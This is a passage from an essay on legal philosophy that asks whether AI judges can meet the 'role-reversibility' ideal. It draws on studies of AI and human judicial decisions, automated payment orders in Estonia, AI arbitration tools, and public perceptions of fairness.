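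A defender of role-reversibility need not accept that choice. People commonly think, without a complete theory of the good, that judges should follow rules and also that they should sometimes spare someone. Still, Kieffaber has identified a form of self-rule that human courts provide badly, the ability to plan one's life around knowing exactly what the law will do.

Henderson's own definition of predictability causes him more trouble. He means results that a person can deduce from written words, and he denies that a despot who always rules in his own interest is predictable in this sense. But Judge.AI works on the same principles as today's language models, which learn from patterns in earlier text. A citizen couldn't deduce its rulings from the statute and would have to ask Judge.AI. The certainty would come from the state's promise to stand by the answer, and human officials can make that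 promise too, as tax authorities do when they issue advance rulings.

The state's choice of model also matters. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, a paper from Vanderbilt Law School, reports 158,388 answers from five leading AI systems that were asked whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. Both models were very consistent, but they disagreed with each other almost completely. A country that used only one of them would treat like cases alike, but the officials who chose it would have settled a disputed question of contract law, perhaps without noticing.

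### When sympathy moves the judge

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a mock appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The case came from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its four versions varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment, while the judges responded to sympathy and were less bound by precedent. Only about eight judges read each version, so a few different votes could have changed the human result.

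The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge, as they describe in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they lightly edited. They asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

GPT-4o is now several generations old, but Posner reported a similar pattern in an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* In a later experiment, judges had to work out which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. But Posner doubts that this makes the models better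 judges. He pointed out that law students are formalists too, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

The question is less decisive than it sounds because the experiment cannot show why judges depart from rules. Experience may have taught them when rules produce injustice, or they may have become less careful because nobody grades their work any more. The votes would be the same in either case.

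Formalism is not a fixed trait of language models either. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models play jurors with different backgrounds in controversial criminal cases. These simulated jurors held on to their first impressions and tended to decide by ideology or affinity with the defendant. An emotional statement from the defendant could help or hurt him. The trials were simplified and took place entirely in text, so the models had no facial expressions or tone of voice to consider. Even so, the result suggests that developers can get a model to respond to a defendant's story, and that it may then acquire some of the faults of human jurors.

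It is hard to say whether the judges in the war crimes experiment showed mercy. Each judge saw either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant, and without a neutral version for comparison, they may have been lenient toward the first or harsh toward the second. Only leniency resembles mercy. The judges were also deciding on appeal whether a lower court had got the law right, and a judge who lets sympathy tilt a legal ruling acts less openly than one who spares a guilty man part of his sentence. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez can therefore defend mercy without defending what these judges did. A better test would add a neutral defendant and ask judges to pass sentence after a conviction. Merciful judges would sentence the sympathetic defendant to less time than the neutral defendant, without sentencing the unsympathetic defendant to more.

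Even genuine mercy faces Dan Markel's objection that it treats offenders unequally. Suppose two burglars with the same record commit the same crime, and the judge spares the one whose story moves her. The usual defence is that the other burglar has no complaint because he got what he deserved, just as a creditor who forgives one debt does not wrong the other debtors. But the creditor gives away his own money, while the judge exercises a power that belongs to the public, so the second burglar can fairly ask why she used it in someone else's favour.

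Role-reversibility suggests that the two burglars are equal in standing despite their unequal sentences, because each faces a judge who might have been in his place. This answer works only if the judge can imagine herself as either man. A judge from a comfortable family may find it easier to think "there but for the grace of god" about a banker's son than about a man who sleeps in a doorway. If so, mercy will depend on class, and Markel's objection becomes one about bias.

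### Prejudice in people and programs

Volokh worries about human prejudice, which is very hard to prove in any one case because a judge may react to a defendant's race, accent or clothes without knowing it. Programs are easier to test for prejudice, since researchers can run the same case through a program a thousand times and change only the defendant's name.

However, programs learn from human records. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, follows the legal scholar Sandra Mayson in arguing that prediction reproduces patterns from the past. If police have made more arrests in one neighbourhood because they patrolled it more, a program that learns from arrests will rate that neighbourhood's residents as more dangerous. Avery adds that different measures of fairness conflict with one another.

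In an invented example, a program predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will. In each group, the program flags 80 per cent of future reoffenders, and 80 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in group A, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 people in group B, 4 of them wrongly. But only 50 people in group A will not reoffend, so their chance of being wrongly flagged is 20 per cent. In group B, 80 people will not reoffend, and their chance is 5 per cent. Better programming cannot equalise all three percentages across the groups unless the predictions become perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

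Someone therefore has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most. Avery thinks people should make this choice publicly, as a matter of policy, and revisit it over time. Human judges make similar choices, but case by case and rarely openly, so an AI judge has an advantage on bias because its errors are easier to find and argue about. Role-reversibility does not remove that advantage, but it can add a reason to leave the choice between kinds of unfairness to people who will live under the result.

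### Courts that already fall short

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson admit that class and race may already defeat role-reversibility in American courts. They see judges as less interchangeable with defendants than jurors are, but jury service is restricted too. Federal law bars people convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison from serving on federal juries, unless they have regained their civil rights. They can still be judged without being able to judge others, like the low-born in the caste system that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use as a comparison.

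Few defendants are tried by a jury anyway. The Pew Research Center counted 71,954 defendants in federal criminal cases in the 2022 fiscal year. Only 1,669, or 2.3 per cent, went to trial, and some of those trials were before a judge alone. Nearly nine in ten pleaded guilty.

This weakens the ideal as an argument against AI judges in particular, though it doesn't refute the ideal itself, just as rigged elections don't refute democracy. A man with an old felony conviction who pleads guilty before a judge from a much wealthier background has very little role-reversibility to lose. If a program sentenced him more evenly, the gain might be worth more to him than the loss.

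Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that the courts' failures can be fixed. Congress could repeal the jury ban, and governments could appoint judges from a wider range of backgrounds, but no such reform would make today's software a possible defendant. This is a good reason not to make the failure permanent by adopting AI judges, but it does not help defendants sentenced before the reforms arrive. Anyone who takes role-reversibility seriously in the United States should therefore probably worry first about plea bargaining and the jury ban, which affect defendants now.

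### A formal ideal and its purposes

Ebrahimi Afrouzi replied in 2023 that AI judges might serve the ends of role-reversibility by other means. This objection is more fundamental because it would apply even if courts were perfectly equal. He accepts that democracies need role-reversibility while judges are human, but argues that formal and substantive ideals that often go together can separate when a new technology arrives.

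A familiar rule for sharing a cake illustrates the argument. One child cuts and the other chooses first, which gives the cutter a reason to make the slices equal. Children need the rule because they are greedy. If a machine with no appetite cuts the cake exactly in half, nobody needs the rule, and it would be odd to complain that the machine never risked getting the smaller slice.

Role-reversibility plausibly serves restraint on power and equal standing in the same way. A judge who might one day be a defendant has a reason not to stretch the criminal law or approve cruel punishments, but a program with no interests of its own may not need that reason. On equal standing, Pasquale's Jotwell review contrasts the rule of law with "rule by law", under which the authorities stand above the citizens they judge. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could answer, as Sparks and Jayaram do, that a defendant before a program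 is not under another person's power, provided that ministers cannot exempt themselves from its judgments.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson respond that role-reversibility has intrinsic value. If so, listing the ends that an AI judge could serve will never be enough. But they need to support the claim with a case in which every other end is met and something is still missing.

Elections may provide one. Suppose a program could predict with perfect accuracy how everyone would vote, and the government used its predictions instead of holding the election. The same candidates would win, but many people would feel they had lost something because they would no longer be choosing their government. Avery makes a similar point about law. People are content to call a robot's work surgery once the robot operates well enough, but law's authority may depend partly on human participation in making it.

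The election example supports juries, where citizens take part in judging. It gives much weaker support to career judges, since most citizens take no more part in their decisions than in a program's. It also shows the value of taking part in judging, which is different from the value of being open to judgment. A country could let diplomats with complete immunity from prosecution sit on its juries, and they would take part without risking a trial. If that seems wrong, it is probably because people with immunity might be careless or feel superior, and those are the substantive problems that Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks an AI judge might avoid.

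Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have given him a partial answer. They make a plausible case that citizens' participation in juries is valuable in itself, but they have not shown the same for a professional judge's liability to stand trial. The later appeal to mercy does not show it either, because it accepts his view that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves.

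## How far the argument reaches beyond criminal law

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take no definitive position on which decisions need role-reversibility, though they strongly suspect that those in criminal justice do. Elsewhere, they expect the trade-off between role-reversibility and the benefits of automation to depend on how often a decision comes up, how complex it is and how serious its effects are. These factors can conflict. A welfare agency decides a huge number of claims, which makes automation attractive, but a person whose claim is refused can lose their home, which makes it matter more who decides.

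The two versions of the argument also seem to cover different decisions, although this is an inference that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson do not state. The democratic version of 2019 applies wherever someone decides in the public's name. The mercy version of 2023 applies only where there is room for leniency, so it does not cover an official who calculates a pension.

### Civil trials

Almost anyone, including a judge, can sue or be sued. A judge who hears a claim about a car crash could later cause a crash and be sued for it, since judicial immunity generally covers rulings but not driving. Role-reversibility is arguably more realistic in such a case than in a robbery trial, because far more judges drive than commit robbery. Pasquale's review in Jotwell mentions the shame that can follow liability for drunk driving or pollution, and a judge held liable could feel that shame too.

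The role-reversibility condition fits less well when one party is a company. If a bank sues a borrower, a juror could trade places with the borrower but not with the bank. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that people act through companies, and that those people could trade places with the juror. That answer is plausible for a family building firm but strained for a corporation owned mostly by pension funds.

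The democratic version still has some force in civil cases. When a jury decides how much care a factory owes its neighbours, it fills in a rule that everyone lives under, much as a criminal jury does. Civil cases leave less room for mercy. A judge who excuses a careless driver from paying compensation gives up money owed to the victim, and only the victim can properly forgive that debt. Punitive damages are an exception, because American courts award them to punish and could reduce them while still compensating the claimant in full. The 2023 argument from mercy is therefore a much weaker objection to an AI judge in a contract case than the 2019 democratic argument.

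Many civil claims need hardly any judgment. After *Wired* reported in 2019 that Estonia was designing a robot judge, the country became the standard example of one about to install such a judge. In the Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), a spokeswoman called the report misleading and denied that the public sector had such a project "or even an ambition". The ministry did plan to automate orders for payment, a simple debt procedure that a single courthouse department runs and that made up around half of all civil cases.

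Estonia has since gone some way towards doing so. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Estonia* (2026), a profile of the country's use of AI in justice, computers now generate payment orders for claims of up to €8,000, using information the parties supply. Creditors can enforce these orders like judgments. Court staff still check matters such as jurisdiction and whether the documents have reached the debtor. Under a development plan for the courts up to 2030, AI would draft decisions in standardised cases, and judges would keep final responsibility.

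The denial and the automation are compatible, because a payment order is meant for debts that nobody disputes. If the debtor objects, the simplified procedure ends. A defender of role-reversibility can accept this fairly easily, since the computer doesn't resolve any dispute between the parties. But debtors who don't object haven't always agreed, so how acceptable the arrangement is depends on how easy it is to object. A debtor who was too ill to open her post may face an enforceable order that nobody has thought about, and the Blavatnik School of Government notes that the official description does not expressly tell parties that the first decision is semi-automatic.

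### Benefits and other official decisions

In his Jotwell review, Pasquale extends role-reversibility to government agencies, writing of the common humanity of the litigant and the judge, "or agency director, or commissioner". The extension makes sense in one respect, because an official who decides disability claims could become disabled herself.

Pasquale also criticises the test American courts use to decide how much procedure a claimant is owed. It comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without first holding a hearing. Courts weigh the claimant's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the cost to the government. Pasquale objects that this calculation has often left out the claimant's dignity. A cheap and accurate program would do very well under it, so role-reversibility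 would count only if courts added it to the factors they weigh.

Sparks and Jayaram think officials' discretion is the problem. They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with her choices at will, even if that person never uses it, as with a slave who has a kind master. Pettit thinks official discretion is acceptable under certain conditions, for example if citizens can contest decisions and the law punishes abuse. But Sparks and Jayaram suspect that anyone the police have searched without consent, on a vague standard such as "reasonable suspicion", will feel dominated even if the officer met all of Pettit's conditions. A program has no will of its own, and a claimant does not have to flatter it or worry about its mood.

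Role-reversibility does little to help a benefits claimant. The official handling her case may one day need benefits too, but can still decide it either way today. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are concerned with whether the claimant and the official have equal standing under the law, while Sparks and Jayaram are concerned with the official's power over the claimant. A benefits office can easily provide equal standing without limiting that power.

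Sparks and Jayaram consider the objection that the program only carries out the will of whoever designed it. They answer that a general choice made in advance is less threatening than an official's choice about one particular person. They also set three conditions: the people's representatives should put the system in place, citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and it should give weight only to factors that everyone can accept. They say a private bank's lending algorithm could fail all three.

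This answer is convincing for clear rules, such as an income limit. It is weaker for judgments such as whether someone is well enough to work, because a few designers would take over a power that thousands of officials used to share. A system that learns from past decisions may also rely on factors that nobody has chosen or accepted.

The disagreement is sharpest over appeals. Sparks and Jayaram observe that an appeal to a human brings discretion back, which they think may be a reason to automate appeals too. The Association of European Administrative Judges, whose members hear people's challenges to decisions by public authorities, wants to keep that stage human. In its *Ljubljana Statement on AI* (2025), it declares that AI "shall never replace human judges" and should not provide "a simulacrum of decision-making". It welcomes AI as a tool for judges and accepts that agencies will use it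 to make decisions, provided that they disclose this in court and are ready to supply the documentation. Similarly, the Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI for courts list guaranteed access to a human judge among their core principles.

Neither position endorses role-reversibility. The Association of European Administrative Judges calls justice "fundamentally a human-driven activity" and stresses the interaction between the court, the parties and their representatives. A judge who could never be put on trial could interact with them just as well. Judges also have an obvious interest in remaining necessary. Still, automating first decisions and having humans hear appeals is a version of the division of labour that Re and Solow-Niederman discuss, and it is a workable compromise for benefits claims. But claimants who are too ill or too discouraged to appeal get only the program's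 decision.

### Immigration removal

Deportation is the hardest case for the democratic version. A government cannot lawfully deport its own citizens, so a citizen who decides removal cases cannot face removal herself, and in that respect she is in the king's position. A naturalised judge comes closer to meeting the condition, because she may once have been at risk of removal and could lose her citizenship if she obtained it by fraud. But most citizens acquired their citizenship at birth and have never faced either risk.

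Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's principle rules out most of the people who now decide removal cases, unless accidents of birth, such as being born abroad, count as contingent events. But if they do count, the principle no longer rules out caste, because a high-caste judge might have been born into a low caste. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use caste as an example of what their principle forbids.

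One response is to apply the principle only among citizens, since the "we" who impose constraints on ourselves are the people who make the law. But the argument would then not cover people who cannot vote and who may lose their home, job and family in a single hearing. Another response is to accept the result and change who decides. A panel that included permanent residents, whom the government can deport, would satisfy the condition better than a panel of citizens. Under either response, role-reversibility gives no reason to prefer a panel of native-born citizens to an AI judge.

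Mercy is a stronger reason than role-reversibility for keeping human judges in immigration cases. American law lets immigration judges cancel the removal of some long-settled residents who have become deportable, and even a resident who meets the legal requirements has no right to this relief. A judge who grants it to a man with a criminal record may be showing mercy in the strict sense, although she could never be in his place. The case for a human judge would then rest on how judges use their discretion, and American immigration judges have long differed widely in how often they grant asylum. Sparks and Jayaram want to remove this kind of dependence on another person's will.

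Even so, Sparks and Jayaram admit some discomfort with a machine deciding people's immigration status or sending them to jail. They suggest that theories of freedom and equality may have focused on removing bad relationships with those in power and neglected the value of good ones. This may explain the unease better than role-reversibility does. A man facing deportation might want someone with power over his life to listen to him and answer him, which a citizen can do even though citizens don't face deportation themselves.

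### Private arbitration

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. Volokh proposes trying AI judging there first, long before the public would be willing to impose it on criminal defendants. He expects many businesses to care more about time and money than about "abstract legitimacy or human empathy". They might begin with narrow procedural disputes, such as which documents one side must hand over. For consumer disputes, he suggests that a consumer group and a business group agree on a set of test cases and acceptable results, and endorse the AI program if it reaches those results.

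Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration*, argue that the U.S. Federal Arbitration Act, under which courts enforce arbitration agreements, already lets parties choose an AI arbitrator by contract. They add that if informed adults make this choice, a machine's lack of empathy or the chance that it might discriminate doesn't give outsiders grounds to forbid it.

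Neither version of the role-reversibility argument gives much reason to object when two companies agree to have an AI arbitrate their dispute. The arbitrator does not decide on the public's behalf, so the public has not handed over its judgment. The companies want what the contract gives them, and mercy to one would come at the other's expense. The public becomes involved only if a court has to enforce the award.

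Consent is much weaker when an arbitration clause is in the small print of a phone contract or a job offer. The customer or employee can rarely negotiate it, and may lose access to a public court without noticing. Volokh's test cases would help show that the program is unbiased, but a consumer group that approves the program has not consented on any customer's behalf. If these clauses named an AI arbitrator, companies could in effect move disputes under a large body of public law, including protection against discrimination at work, to a judge that nobody could sue.

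Arbitrators have not yet gone that far. In *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the American Arbitration Association announced a tool for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. The association trained it on past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. According to the association's current product page, *AI Arbitrator*, the tool now also takes commercial cases, and both sides must opt in. The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties check the summary. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts a proposed award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award.

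If the human arbitrator really decides, the AI Arbitrator is not an AI judge, despite its name. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says that "no case is decided solely by AI" and that the arbitrator is responsible for catching errors. But the parties see neither the AI's analysis of the issues nor its draft award, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed. It would help if the association published how often arbitrators depart from the draft, though the figure could be read in different ways. If arbitrators almost never changed anything, Volokh would conclude that the program was nearly ready to decide cases itself, while a critic would suspect that it had been deciding them all along.

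The tool had not issued its first award by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association advertises decisions that come 20 to 25 per cent faster, but it gave the same figure in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed it to early testing. It expects to move into consumer and employment disputes eventually, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. The same article describes *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the first case in which a party asked a court to decide whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced his role.

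### What the public thinks is fair

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments on whether laypeople think human judges are fairer than AI judges. Earlier research had found that people obey the law partly because they see its procedures as just, which gave the question practical importance. Participants saw human judges as fairer, but in some circumstances they considered a robot court no less fair. Chen and colleagues conclude that the public may not believe human judges have an "irreducible" advantage.

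A larger follow-up, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when a human reviews the machine's work. Across two experiments, 7,651 people evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation. Human review closed the fairness gap, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

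Some evidence suggests that the preference for human judges depends on the kind of case, but the reported difference is small. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 American study in which Kim and Peng found a general aversion to AI judges but slightly more social approval of them in cases that centred on fairness. Members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. This seems inconsistent with the reaction of Black liberals to human review, although the two studies asked different questions. The review also cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 56 per cent of Americans found the use of automated risk scores in parole decisions unacceptable and 42 per cent found it acceptable. Those scores only inform a human decision, so the survey measured unease about algorithms in criminal justice more than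 opposition to AI judges.

None of these results can establish whether role-reversibility is required. People can be wrong about whether a judgment is truly their own, as subjects who revered their king might have been. For example, when a judge approves an algorithm's recommendations almost without reading them, the algorithm is still the defendant's real judge. Yet participants in the follow-up experiments thought, on average, that this procedure was as fair as an ordinary human one.

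The human and algorithmic judges in the experiments also differ in many ways besides whether they could be judged themselves. A participant may prefer the human because she expects fewer mistakes or because human judges are familiar. To test whether people care about role-reversibility itself, researchers could use only human judges and vary only whether the law applies to them. One group would read about an ordinary judge, and another about an equally experienced judge with lifelong immunity from prosecution. A deportation version could compare a judge who is a native-born citizen with one who is a permanent resident.
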